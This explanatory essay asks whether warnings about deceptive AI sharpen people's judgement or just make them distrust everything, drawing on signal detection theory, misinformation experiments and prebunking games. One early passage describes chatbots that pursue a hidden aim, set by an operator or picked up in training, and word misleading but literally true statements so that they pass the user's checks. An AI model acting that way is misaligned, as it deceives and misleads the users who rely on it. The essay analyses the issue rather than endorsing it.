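# Do public warnings about deceptive AI calibrate trust or produce blanket distrust?

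## How to tell calibrated trust from blanket distrust

Public warnings about deceptive AI tell people that an AI system's output may mislead them. Governments issue such warnings, newsrooms publish guides to spotting fabricated video, AI companies note beside the chat window that the chatbot can make mistakes, and some developers report that their own models have deceived testers. Those who issue these warnings presumably hope for calibrated trust, which is high where a source is reliable and low where it is not. The fear is that the warnings will instead produce blanket distrust, where people believe less of everything, including accurate safety information.

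Misinformation researchers have predicted both calibrated trust and blanket distrust. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* that fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation make people more sceptical of all information, including accurate information. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026) analysed 33 experiments on prebunking, which shows people weakened examples of manipulation to help them recognise it later. In *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, they found that prebunking made people better at telling credible content from manipulative content, though other researchers dispute this for prebunking games. Both groups expect a warning to lower belief in false material, but they disagree about how it affects belief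 in true material.

### What a warning can be about

"AI can deceive you" covers at least three situations, and a lesson learned in one may be useless in another.

A deepfake is video, audio or an image that someone has fabricated or altered with AI to seem authentic. A person does the deceiving, using AI as a tool. Viewers have to tell fabricated clips from real ones, and if they doubt too much, they disbelieve genuine footage.

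Nobody intends a chatbot's honest errors. It gives right and wrong answers in much the same confident tone, so a well-calibrated user trusts it more on some topics than on others and checks the claims that matter, while a user who distrusts it across the board also rejects its right answers.

A chatbot or other model may also have a hidden aim. Its operator may have told it to promote a product or a political view, for example, or it may have come out of training with a goal it conceals. Its misleading statements cluster around topics relevant to that aim. Each statement may be literally true, and the system may word it to pass whatever check the user has learned. Evidence that people can learn to spot deepfakes is therefore weak evidence that they can learn to spot hidden aims.

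### Trust and reliance

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, argue that asking people whether they trust an AI system, the usual way to measure trust, does not show whether they rely on it appropriately. They separate trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is what people observably do with the system's advice. Overreliance is following wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting right advice. They reviewed 22 studies that measured these errors directly.

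How much people say they trust an AI is only loosely related to whether they follow its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between people's scores on a trust scale and their tendency to follow the AI's recommendation was 0.425, so trust scores explained less than a fifth of the variation in behaviour. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) said they distrusted AI because it hallucinates (makes up statements) and is weak at mathematics, but they still relied on it heavily. Participants in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) rated one assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability and still followed it on 61% of final trials. A warning may therefore lower trust ratings by half a point without changing what people do.

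A lower trust rating can also accompany good behaviour. One participant in the study of explanations said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Warnings are meant to prompt roughly this response, but on a trust scale it looks the same as cynicism.

To judge whether people's trust is calibrated, a researcher also needs a record of the system's performance. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (XAI is AI that displays some grounds for its outputs), Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) had 418 people in the UK each assess 15 AI judgements of skin lesions, then compared their ratings with the AI's actual performance on those cases. The study tested five ways of introducing the system. Only the introduction disclosing that slightly rotating or blurring the photograph could greatly change the AI's prediction reliably affected calibration, and only in the ratings of single cases.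 The particular set of 15 cases a person saw explained substantially more of the variation than the introduction did.

### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory is the standard tool for separating good judgement from general suspicion. According to the John Templeton Foundation's *Gullibility's Mirror Image*, a paper on detecting targets by pulsed radar laid the groundwork for the theory, which researchers later applied to the study of vision, medical diagnosis and, in recent years, misinformation. A radar operator who reports every blip on a noisy screen will never miss an aircraft, so he will look highly skilled if we count only the aircraft he catches. To judge his skill, we also need to know how often he reports an aircraft when nothing is there.

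Batailler, Brannon and colleagues apply the same reasoning to readers in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*. Each item seems false to the reader to some degree. False items seem falser on average, but not always, so the reader's impressions form two overlapping bell curves, one for true items and one for false. The reader sets a cut-off and rejects any item that seems falser than that. A warning can move the curves further apart, so that the reader is better able to tell false items from true ones, or it can lower the cut-off, so that the reader rejects more of both.

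Two observable rates are enough to tell these apart. Call it a hit when someone rejects a false or deceptive item, and a false alarm when someone rejects a true or honest one. The function z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, counted in standard deviations: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) about −1. Then

d' = z(hit) − z(false alarm)

c = −½ [z(hit) + z(false alarm)]

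The first quantity, d', measures discrimination, the distance between the two curves. When d' is zero, the person rejects true and false items equally often. Batailler and colleagues give an example near the upper end, where 99% hits and 1% false alarms produce a d' of 4.65. (A perfect score makes d' infinite, so researchers adjust the counts slightly before calculating it.) The second quantity, c, measures response bias, the position of the cut-off. It is zero when the person misses false items as often as they reject true ones, positive when they are reluctant to reject items, and falls as they grow more suspicious. A warning produces blanket distrust if it lowers c without changing d', and it calibrates trust only if it raises d', whatever happens to c.

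Readers comparing these studies need to check which answer counts as a hit, because swapping the answers reverses the sign of c but leaves d' unchanged. Batailler and colleagues count calling real news real as a hit, so a high c indicates a suspicious reader, and "conservative" means slow to believe. If rejecting news were the hit, the formula would be the same, but "conservative" would mean slow to disbelieve. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) counts recognising an AI teammate as an AI as a hit, and it measures bias with a different index, β.

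### A worked example

Suppose a user receives 100 answers from AI assistants, 80 honest and 20 deceptive. Before any warning, the user accepts 90% of the honest answers and 60% of the deceptive ones. The user therefore rightly accepts 72 honest answers and rightly rejects 8 deceptive ones, making 80 correct decisions. The hit rate is 0.40, the false-alarm rate is 0.10, and d' is −0.25 − (−1.28), or 1.03.

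Now compare two warnings. One only adds suspicion: d' stays where it was and the cut-off moves. The other improves discrimination.

| | Honest accepted | Deceptive accepted | d' | c | Right decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any warning | 90% | 60% | 1.03 | 0.77 | 80 |
| After a warning that only adds suspicion | 75% | 36% | 1.03 | 0.16 | about 73 |
| After a warning that improves discrimination | 88% | 30% | 1.70 | 0.33 | about 84 |

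The suspicious user catches nearly five more deceptive answers but wrongly rejects twelve more honest ones. Believing all 100 answers would have produced 80 right decisions, so this warning leaves users worse off than if they had believed everything. With a d' of 1.03 and this mix of answers, even the best cut-off gives only between 81 and 82 right decisions, and it does so by accepting almost everything. Users can do better than that only if they get better at telling honest answers from deceptive ones. The warning that improves this ability also makes the user warier (c drops from 0.77 to 0.33), and acceptance of honest answers falls by two points. A small fall in belief in true material therefore doesn't prove blanket distrust.

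### Two measures that mislead

Many experiments show people only false items and count a drop in belief as success. In the example, a researcher who tested only the deceptive answers would see acceptance fall from 60% to 36% after one warning and to 30% after the other. The researcher would report that both warnings worked, one slightly better, and would miss the twelve honest answers that people also stopped accepting.

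Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work* that a person may look resistant to false headlines simply because she believes few headlines of any kind. When they reanalysed seven studies, they found cases in which a misinformation intervention significantly lowered ratings of false content but lowered ratings of true content just as much. They add that true news is far more common than false news, so general scepticism mostly affects true news. They recommend showing people both kinds, using the average rating of true items minus the average rating of false items as the main result, and then examining each kind separately to see which ratings changed.

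Showing people both honest and deceptive answers is clearly right, but subtracting one acceptance rate from the other is a less safe way to measure discernment. In the worked example, the gap between the two rates is 30 percentage points before any warning and 39 after the warning that only adds suspicion. By that measure the user has become more discerning, yet d' has not changed and the user makes seven more mistakes. The gap grew because, from where it started, the cut-off moved through the thick part of the deceptive curve and only the tail of the honest one.

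*Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* (Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke, 2024) shows that the problem gets worse with rating scales. Higham had marked student essays in Canada, where the average was about 70%, and when he moved to Britain he had to re-mark his first batch to bring the average down to about 62%. He gave the essays lower marks without thinking any less of them. A warning can likewise change the ratings people give headlines without changing their impressions of those headlines.

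To measure the damage, Higham and colleagues modelled raters using a seven-point scale on true and false news. They kept the two curves one standard deviation apart throughout, so discrimination never changed, and varied only how the raters used the scale:

- raters who spread their answers across all seven points produced a true-minus-false difference of 0.997;
- stricter raters, who demanded more evidence before giving a high score, produced 1.184;
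- raters who gave mostly 1s and 7s produced 2.180.

The last group would seem more than twice as discerning as the first. Higham and colleagues recommend a measure called the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which can be read as the chance that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing, and 1 is perfect. Across their three cases, AUC varied by only 0.019.

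Studies that report mean differences can still be useful. As a second step, Guay and colleagues ask researchers to look at true items separately, which would have revealed the fall from 90% to 75% in the example. But a wider gap between true and false ratings does not by itself establish better judgement. If belief in true items has also dropped, the result is ambiguous until somebody calculates d' or AUC.

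### When blanket suspicion pays

In *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*, Gawronski, Nahon and Ng point out that people can accept falsehoods because they cannot tell them from truths, because they accept too much in general, or because they set a lower bar for claims that suit their side. Raising the bar is a sensible aim for people who accept too much, and Gawronski and colleagues insist only that an intervention should never make people worse at telling true from false. They also cite a case in which participants were much more reluctant to share political information than to judge it true, yet their choices of what to share did not distinguish true from false at all.

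How much suspicion is too much depends first on how common deception is. If the worked example is reversed, so that 80 of the 100 answers are deceptive and 20 are honest, the user makes 50 right decisions before any warning. The warning that only adds suspicion raises this to about 66, with the same acceptance rates as in the original example. Rejecting everything would give 80 right decisions, more than even the user with better discrimination, who makes about 74. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the added suspicion starts to help once about 39 answers in 100 are deceptive.

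The two kinds of mistake are rarely equally harmful, though. With the original mix, the suspicious user rejects 12 honest answers to avoid about 4.8 deceptive ones, which is worthwhile if accepting a deceptive answer does more than about 2.5 times as much harm as rejecting an honest one. That is almost certainly true of an instruction to transfer one's savings, but never of a film recommendation. A bank that tells its customers to distrust every request to transfer their savings is giving good advice, even if it doesn't teach them to tell real requests from fake ones.

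In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own judgment, since nothing can be learned from cases where the two agree. They then compare the person's payoff with that of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They divide the shortfall into the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom overall and the loss from following it on the wrong occasions. Because both losses are measured in payoff, minor mistakes count for little. The division resembles the one between c and d' and serves the same purpose, since telling someone to trust AI less can only reduce the first kind of loss.

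*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection to the work of people who must catch an AI's inaccurate or unfair outputs. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses it on more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis, news headlines and deepfake videos. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it contradicted a person's first judgement, people adopted its advice in only 34% of the cases where it was right, and kept their own view in 80% of those where it was wrong. Those pooled rates give a d' of about 0.4, meaning that people were poor at telling right advice from wrong, and they also show a marked leaning towards rejection. Berger and colleagues show that people do best to lean towards acceptance if the AI is more accurate, towards rejection if the human is, and neither way if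 they are equally accurate. People in these studies were already rejecting too much good advice, so a general warning would probably have made them lose more right answers than it saved.

The case against blanket suspicion is stronger for news, because false items are rarer. Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022), in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?*, put misinformation at about 5% of the news people consume online in the United States and Europe, based on estimates that predate the flood of AI-generated media and exclude private chats and memes. They assume that people accept 60% of reliable news and 30% of misinformation, and score the result as reliable items accepted minus false items accepted. In their simulation, ending all belief in misinformation improves the score about as much as raising acceptance of reliable news by one percentage point. Their starting figures actually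 give about 1.6 points, but this hardly weakens the argument. A warning that ended all belief in false news would do no net good if it also lowered acceptance of reliable news by a point or two. With 5 false items in 100, the added suspicion in the worked example would be worthwhile only if believing a falsehood were about twelve times as harmful as rejecting a truth.

Some falsehoods may well be that harmful, but the model excludes extraordinarily damaging ones. Acerbi and colleagues reply that a true report can counter each false one, so believing the truth is correspondingly valuable when believing the falsehood is very harmful. That reply works for a vaccine rumour that has a published correction, but less well for a cloned voice phoning a parent to ask for money, because there may be no true message to counter it.

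## Fact-checks, literacy tips and news about misinformation: a three-country experiment

The harm a warning does depends partly on how people judge news without one. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 303 effect sizes from 67 articles, covering 194,438 people in 40 countries who rated the accuracy of true and false news without any intervention. People rated true news as more accurate than false news in 298 of the 303 cases, and the overall gap was large, at 1.12 standard deviations (Cohen's d).

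Pfänder and Altay also compared two kinds of error, rating true news below the top of the scale and rating false news above the bottom. The first error was larger by 0.32 standard deviations. When they converted every scale to run from 0 to 1, true news averaged 0.60 and false news 0.36, so people rated true news 0.40 too low and false news 0.36 too high. People already lean slightly towards doubt, which causes more mistakes than a lean towards belief would when most news is true.

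The finding that people lean towards doubt is less robust than the finding that they can tell true news from false. The lean was about half a standard deviation in studies with a four-point scale and close to zero in those with a seven-point scale. People doubted news that favoured the other political side but showed no clear lean on news that favoured their own. Most of the studies also took their false items from fact-checking websites, and these items may be easier to recognise than false news in general. In three papers that instead collected headlines automatically as media outlets published them, people were worse at telling true from false and leaned towards believing too much.

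### The experiment

From August to October 2022, Hoes and colleagues ran the same online experiment with 2,008 people in the United States, 2,147 in Poland and 1,972 in Hong Kong. They assigned participants randomly to a control group or one of six treatments, each consisting of two posts on a mock Facebook page. Three treatments imitated common ways of fighting misinformation. The other three were versions redesigned to lower belief in false claims without making people doubt true ones.

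- **Fact-checks.** The usual version stresses who made the false claim. The posts opened with "Recently", named a politician and reported what he or she had "claimed". The redesigned version concentrates on the claim itself and avoids blaming anyone.
- **Media literacy tips.** The usual version resembles Facebook's "10 Tips to Spot Fake News". The redesigned version offers tips for spotting biased news, on the grounds that bias is more common than outright falsehood.
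- **News coverage of misinformation.** The usual version reports on misinformation without saying how common it is. The redesigned version adds that it is not widespread.

Hoes and colleagues suspected that the usual messages spread doubt by blaming politicians and media outlets, by exaggerating the threat, and through their tone. They give "Fight the Fake" and "Proceed with Caution" as examples of that tone.

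Afterwards, participants rated the accuracy of three true statements and two false ones, from 1 ("Not at all accurate") to 4 ("Very accurate"). The researchers had invented the false statements, so nobody could have seen them before, and had pre-tested both the true and the false statements for plausibility. Participants also rated their trust in journalists, scientists, fact-checkers, traditional media, university professors, social media and the government.

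### Belief in false and true statements

The table gives the change in average rating compared with the control group, in points on the four-point scale. A dash means that Hoes and colleagues reported no statistically significant change.

| | US: false | US: true | Poland: false | Poland: true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-check stressing the speaker (usual) | −0.35 | −0.11 | −0.21 | – |
| Fact-check stressing the claim (redesigned) | −0.37 | – | −0.29 | −0.16 |
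| Tips on fake news (usual) | −0.14 | – | – | – |
| Tips on biased news (redesigned) | – | −0.10 | – | −0.16 |
| Coverage without context (usual) | −0.14 | −0.13 | – | −0.13 |
| Coverage with context (redesigned) | −0.27 | −0.13 | – | −0.14 |

In Hong Kong, no treatment had a significant effect on either kind of statement, though most of the changes were in the same direction. Hoes and colleagues suggest that the sample may have been too young to show an effect, since younger people may already know more about misinformation. Only 9% of participants were 55 or older, compared with about a third in the other two countries. They also mention Hong Kong's settled political opinions as a possible reason. The experiment can't test either explanation.

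Hoes and colleagues write in their abstract that all the interventions lowered belief in false information and also damaged the credibility of true information. The results for individual countries are less consistent. The usual tips on fake news, which most resemble a public warning, did not significantly lower belief in true statements in either the United States or Poland. The tips on bias lowered belief in true statements in both countries but did not significantly lower belief in false statements in either.

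Most of the treatments also did not change trust in institutions in any of the three countries. Hoes says in the University of Zurich's press release about the experiment, *Interventions against Misinformation also Increase Skepticism toward Reliable Sources*, that public discussion of fake news "erodes trust in reliable news sources". But the experiment itself recorded lower ratings for particular true statements. People can become less sure of a claim without losing trust in journalists or scientists, and that seems to be what happened here.

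Some of these effects are also weaker evidence than others. With six treatments compared against one control group, a few differences will look significant by chance. The usual correction divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. Under that stricter test, only one of the four American falls in belief in true statements remains significant, the one for coverage with context, and only just. All four Polish falls remain significant, but the Polish data contain an inconsistency. The article reports an average of 1.26 for belief in false statements, with a standard deviation of 1.11. On a scale from 1 to 4, an average of 1.26 allows a standard deviation of at most 0.84, so either the figures or the description of the scale must be wrong. Until this is explained, the American results deserve more weight.

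### Better judgement or more suspicion?

In the United States, belief in true statements usually fell less than belief in false ones. News coverage without context came closest to producing blanket distrust, lowering belief in false statements by about 0.17 standard deviations and in true ones by about 0.18. The usual fact-check lowered belief in false statements by about 0.41 standard deviations and in true ones by about 0.16.

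At their reviewers' request, Hoes and colleagues also measured discernment by subtracting ratings of false statements from ratings of true ones. Both kinds of fact-check improved discernment in the United States. No other treatment improved it in either the United States or Poland, and coverage without context made it significantly worse in Poland. Because the measure is a difference in average ratings, the American improvement does not prove that d' rose. It is still the experiment's best evidence of better judgement, because belief in false statements fell much further than belief in true ones. Fact-checks may work better than the other treatments because they address a particular claim, while tips and coverage tell people only that falsehoods are circulating.

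Hoes and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could calculate d' or AUC. They would have to pool answers across participants, since five statements are too few to measure one person's discrimination precisely.

A treatment can improve discernment and still make people less accurate overall, because most news is true. Suppose someone reads 95 true items and 5 false ones, roughly the mix that Acerbi, Altay and Mercier estimated for online news, and that the American effects apply to every item. After coverage without context, ratings of the false items improve by about 0.7 points in total, while ratings of the true items worsen by about 12. After the usual fact-check, ratings of the false items improve by about 1.8 points, while ratings of the true items worsen by about 10. The calculation is crude because a slightly lower rating doesn't necessarily turn belief into disbelief.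 But on these assumptions, even the treatments that most improved discernment did more harm than good, unless believing a falsehood is several times as bad as doubting a truth.

The redesigned fact-check did not significantly lower belief in true statements in the United States, but the experiment was far too small to show that this or any of the other treatments is safe for someone who reads mostly true news. The fact-check's benefit on the same 100 items is about 1.9 points, which would be wiped out if the rating of each true item fell by just 0.02 points. The experiment could measure such changes only to within about 0.1 points either way, so "no significant effect" should not reassure anyone deciding whether to issue a warning.

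When Hoes and colleagues questioned the American participants again a week later, all the effects, good and bad, had disappeared. Two Facebook posts evidently don't make people cynical for long. People who see such messages every week might respond differently, but we can't know that from a single exposure.

### The redesigned versions

In almost every comparison, Hoes and colleagues found no significant difference between the redesigned messages and the usual ones. Adding context to news coverage in the United States came with a larger fall in belief in false statements (0.27 points instead of 0.14), but belief in true statements fell just as far. Contrary to the researchers' hopes, the fact-check that avoided blame in Poland lowered belief in true statements, while the one that named a politician had no significant effect on it.

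However, this was not a demanding test of the usual messages against the redesigned ones. Hoes and colleagues changed only one element of each message to isolate the cause of any difference, and many participants missed the change. In each country, 30% to 38% failed a question checking whether they had noticed what their posts were about. Excluding them did not change the results. But a further analysis using Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit two hypotheses, gave moderate evidence that the usual and redesigned versions did differ, so Hoes and colleagues advise caution. They also think the coverage with context was too vague, because it said misinformation was not widespread without giving a number.

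### Earlier experiments on general warnings

A general warning had already lowered belief in true headlines five years before. In May 2017, Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2020), in *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, recruited 2,994 Americans through Amazon's marketplace for online piecework. Some saw a message modelled on Facebook's advice about spotting false news, and others saw a similar-looking image with harmless instructions. They then rated six false political headlines and three true ones on the same four-point scale that Hoes and colleagues later used. (A separate control group rated the claims without seeing headlines at all.)

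The warning lowered ratings of false headlines by 0.08 points and of true headlines by 0.12. Both effects are small, and the difference between them was not significant. Participants became slightly more doubtful of both kinds of headline, with no sign that they had become better at telling them apart. The warning cast some doubt on the true headlines as a set, even though they included well-known facts such as Neil Gorsuch's confirmation to the Supreme Court, which most participants rated "Very accurate".

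Clayton and colleagues also tested tags on particular headlines. Without a tag or a warning, 29% of ratings of false headlines were "Somewhat accurate" or "Very accurate". A "Disputed" tag lowered this to 19%, and a "Rated false" tag lowered it to 16%. Neither tag measurably changed belief in true headlines. The warning did not make the tags more effective, but the tags may have made the warning less harmful. Among people who also saw "Rated false" tags, the warning made almost no difference to ratings of true headlines (an estimated rise of 0.02 points instead of a fall of 0.12). Perhaps people who can see which headlines a fact-checker has rejected have less reason to suspect the rest. This is a guess based on one of several comparisons, and Clayton and colleagues made no prediction about it.

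Van der Meer, Hameleers and Ohme (2023), in *Can Fighting Misinformation Have a Negative Spillover Effect?*, looked only at true headlines. In January 2022 they had 1,305 Americans read an article and then rate the credibility of four accurate news items from 0 to 100. The article was either misinformation, the same misinformation followed by a fact-check, a warning about misinformation, a message putting the threat in proportion, or, for the control group, a report on the restoration of a painting. One version of the warning included the words "our current information environment is threatened by the spread of misinformation".

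People who had read the warning rated the true items as less credible than the control group did. So did people who had read misinformation, but not those who had read misinformation and then a fact-check. Because participants rated no false headlines, the experiment can't separate general suspicion from the ability to tell true from false (d'). Van der Meer and colleagues left false headlines out on purpose, because most news is true and because false headlines might themselves make people suspicious. The design is still a good test of how much a warning lowers the credibility of accurate news.

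The message that put the threat in proportion told people that relatively few of them come across false information and that they should not distrust all news by default. It did not raise credibility above the control group's level, but people who read it rated true news as more credible than those who read the warning, so it at least avoided the warning's harm. The coverage with context that Hoes and colleagues tested carried a similar message and still lowered belief in true statements. This may be because it was still a news report about misinformation, while van der Meer and colleagues presented their message as a public service announcement urging people to keep trusting reliable news.

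Later work has not settled which wording is best. In *Striking the balance between fake and real*, Hameleers and van der Meer (2026) tested media literacy messages that balanced a warning about misinformation with a reminder that honest information is abundant. Some warnings were general and others were about a specific topic. The messages had no overall effect on how well people told true from false. They lowered some people's belief in misinformation and some people's belief in accurate information, depending on how much people already trusted the media. An average effect close to zero may therefore combine a benefit for one group with harm to another, and a government that sends everyone the same warning can't limit it to the group that benefits.

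Asking people to help fight misinformation has a similar drawback. In the three experiments in *Shoves, nudges and combating misinformation*, an appeal to people's ability to help made them less willing to believe and share false posts, but also less willing to share harmless true ones.

Telling people what they can rely on is a more promising approach. Pfänder and Altay argue that there is more room to raise belief in true news than to lower belief in false news that fact-checkers have already identified. They cite a 2024 study by Altay, De Angelis and Hoes in which literacy tips promoting reliable news improved discernment and raised trust in traditional media.

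## Prebunking games and videos: better judgement or more suspicion

A general warning tells people that falsehoods are circulating but doesn't show them what one looks like. Prebunking, also called inoculation, adds examples. It is based on an analogy with vaccines that the psychologist William McGuire drew in the 1960s. Exposure to a weakened misleading argument might prepare a person to resist the full-strength version, as exposure to a weakened virus prepares the body.

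*Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* (Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how inoculation should work. It begins with a warning that someone may try to manipulate you, which should make you want to defend yourself. It then gives a weakened example of the manipulation and explains how to recognise and refute it. A public announcement that AI can deceive gives the warning without the example or the refutation.

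McGuire's inoculations each protected one attitude against attack. Recent ones teach people to recognise techniques, such as conspiracy theories or attacks on an opponent's character, in the hope of protecting them against many false claims.

### The Bad News game

The best-known inoculation is Bad News, a free browser game that takes about 15 minutes. The player produces fake news, choosing which stories to post to gain followers, and loses if their credibility falls to zero. They earn a badge for each of six techniques: impersonating people, stirring up emotion, polarising groups, spreading conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling (provoking outrage online). People have played the game more than a million times. The UK Cabinet Office and the World Health Organization support Go Viral!, a similar five-minute game about COVID-19 misinformation. In *Psychological inoculation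 improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) developed five short videos that teach people about manipulation techniques.

In an early study, *Good News about Bad News*, Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2020) had 196 people rate 18 false headlines before and after playing either the prebunking game Bad News or Tetris. They concluded that Bad News significantly improved people's ability to spot misinformation techniques. Participants also rated three true headlines, but the article did not report those ratings, so readers could not tell whether players had become more discerning or merely more suspicious.

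### The 2023 reanalysis

In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalyzed the raw data from five papers on the games Bad News and Go Viral!, including the true items. They used receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves to separate discrimination from suspicion.

An ROC curve uses the whole of a rating scale. Suppose a reader rates headlines for reliability from 1 to 7. We can count only ratings of 1 as rejections, then ratings of 1 and 2, then 1 to 3, and so on up to 6. Each cut-off gives a hit rate (the share of false items rejected) and a false-alarm rate (the share of true items rejected). Plotting hits against false alarms for all six cut-offs produces the curve. If the reader can't tell true from false, the two rates are equal at every cut-off and the points fall on a diagonal line.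 The better the reader discriminates, the further the curve bows towards the top left corner, where the reader rejects every false item and no true one. (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham plot acceptances instead of rejections, which leaves the area under the curve unchanged.)

Added suspicion moves a user along the same ROC curve, while better discrimination moves the user to a higher one. In the earlier worked example, the user began with 10% false alarms and 40% hits, and the warning that only added suspicion raised these to 25% and 64%. Both points lie on the same curve, which has an area under it (AUC) of about 0.77. The warning that improved discrimination gave 12% false alarms and 70% hits, a point on a higher curve with an AUC of about 0.89.

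To measure suspicion, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham used an index called B″D. If T is the share of true items that a person believes and F the share of false ones, then

B″D = [(1 − T)(1 − F) − TF] / [(1 − T)(1 − F) + TF]

The index is −1 for someone who believes everything and +1 for someone who rejects everything, so it rises with suspicion, whereas c falls. In the worked example, the warning that only added suspicion raises the index from −0.86 to −0.26.

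The table gives their results for four of the Bad News experiments. Roozenbeek and van der Linden ran the 2019 survey inside the game itself, without a control group. Maertens and colleagues ran the two 2021 experiments and tested people several times after the game. The table averages those later tests.

| Experiment | Game | People | AUC before and after | B″D before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
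| 2019 online survey | Bad News | 13,564 | 0.88, 0.91 | −0.09, 0.04 |
| Basol and colleagues | Bad News | 96 | 0.73, 0.75 | 0.07, 0.24 |
| | Tetris | 102 | 0.70, 0.71 | 0.03, 0.07 |
| 2021, first experiment | Bad News | 58 | 0.88, 0.88 | −0.16, 0.14 |
| | Tetris | 60 | 0.87, 0.86 | −0.21, −0.14 |
| 2021, second experiment | Bad News | 54 | 0.74, 0.77 | 0.05, 0.20 |
| | Tetris | 56 | 0.71, 0.71 | −0.01, 0.03 |

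In all four, players of Bad News became clearly more suspicious. Only the 2019 survey showed a significant improvement in discrimination, and Modirrousta-Galian and Higham attribute it to the choice of headlines. The two true headlines reported well-known events, and players already rated them close to the top of the scale. The researchers had made up the three false ones, so players were less sure about them. A player who becomes more suspicious of everything will still believe news she already knows to be true but will doubt the made-up headlines more, so her added suspicion will look like better judgement.

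Across all five papers, discrimination rose by 0.17 standard deviations among people who played an inoculation game and by 0.09 among those who didn't, a difference of 0.08 that was not significant. Suspicion rose by 0.57 standard deviations among players and by 0.16 among the others, a significant difference of 0.41.

The paper's title is stronger than these figures justify. They imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.4 for the gain in discrimination, which includes a useful improvement. The evidence that the games make people more suspicious is much stronger than the evidence that they don't improve judgement.

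The suspicion seems to fade. In the second 2021 experiment, it was gone nine weeks after the game. In the first, it lasted at least thirteen weeks, but participants rated the same headlines again after one, five and thirteen weeks. Repeated reminders may keep people suspicious. However, the Tetris players had also become more suspicious by the last test, so some of the effect probably came from repeatedly rating mostly false headlines.

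### Four replications with more true items

In spring 2022, four teams of psychology students at the University of Victoria in Canada repeated Basol and colleagues' experiment. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. Each team showed participants 24 false tweets and 8 true ones, updated for a Canadian audience, before and after they played Bad News or Tetris. Of the 353 participants, 180 played Bad News. The table shows how far participants' belief in the tweets fell, in standard deviations.

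| Team | Participants, both games | Fall for false tweets | Fall for true tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad News Bears | 90 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Fake News Dudes | 87 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| P-Hackers | 88 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Bikes | 88 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| All four | 353 | 0.58 (± 0.12) | 0.51 (± 0.11) |

All four teams confirmed the original finding that belief in false tweets fell, but they also found that belief in true tweets fell. Only the Bikes team found a significantly larger effect on false tweets than on true ones, and that difference was only just significant. When Graham and colleagues combined the data and drew ROC curves, the game had no significant effect on AUC, which measures how well people distinguish true tweets from false ones. The data were about eight times as likely if the game had no effect on discrimination as if it had one (Bayes factor 8.4).

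The replications were small, though. Graham and colleagues calculate that they would have had only about an even chance of detecting a difference if the game had lowered belief in false tweets as much as they observed and had not changed belief in true ones. They do not claim that belief in both kinds fell equally, but the fall in belief in true tweets was large and appeared four times.

Players' belief fell further for tweets they had first rated as true than for tweets they had been unsure about. This held even for true tweets they had initially rated 6 or 7 out of 7. High ratings have more room to fall, so this doesn't prove that the game damages well-founded beliefs most. But it is some evidence against the argument that people keep believing what they are already sure of.

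Three quarters of the tweets were false, so suspicion was a sensible response to this test. Even the Tetris players were slightly more suspicious the second time, and the Bad News players were considerably more suspicious.

### Adding practice with feedback

Leder and colleagues, who include the developers of Bad News, changed the game in response to the criticism. They thought players needed practice on true news as well as false, and needed to be told when they were wrong.

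In their first experiment, 191 people played Bad News and then rated twelve new items. Half of them learned after each item whether it was real and which technique, if any, it used. A week later everyone rated the items they had seen before the game. Those who had received feedback rated misinformation 0.56 standard deviations lower (95% interval 0.35 to 0.77) and true news 1.03 higher (0.69 to 1.38) than those who had not.

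Some of that gain may reflect a change in how people used the scale, because the feedback praised only ratings near the ends and could have taught participants to give more extreme answers. To avoid this, a second experiment told one group only whether their ratings were on the right side of the midpoint. A week later, this group rated misinformation 0.35 standard deviations lower and true news 0.47 higher than people without feedback did, a smaller but still substantial benefit. Asking another group to also name the manipulation technique did not help further, and that group's ratings of misinformation were not clearly lower than those of people without feedback.

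Leder and colleagues then added short feedback exercises to the public versions of Bad News and Harmony Square, a similar game in which the player disrupts a peaceful town during an election. The exercises showed players a few headlines. If players wrongly called a real headline misleading, the exercises warned them that "sometimes a headline is just a headline". The table shows how average ratings on a seven-point scale changed from before to after the game.

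| | Misinformation | True news | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony Square alone | −0.38 | −0.36 | 0.02 |
| Harmony Square with feedback | −0.19 | +0.77 | 0.96 |
| Bad News alone | −0.37 | −0.27 | 0.10 |
| Bad News with feedback | −0.26 | +0.20 | 0.46 |

Without feedback, both games lowered ratings of true news, much as the critics had found. With feedback, players rated true news higher than before they played, though their ratings of misinformation fell less. Almost all the improvement came from greater trust in accurate news.

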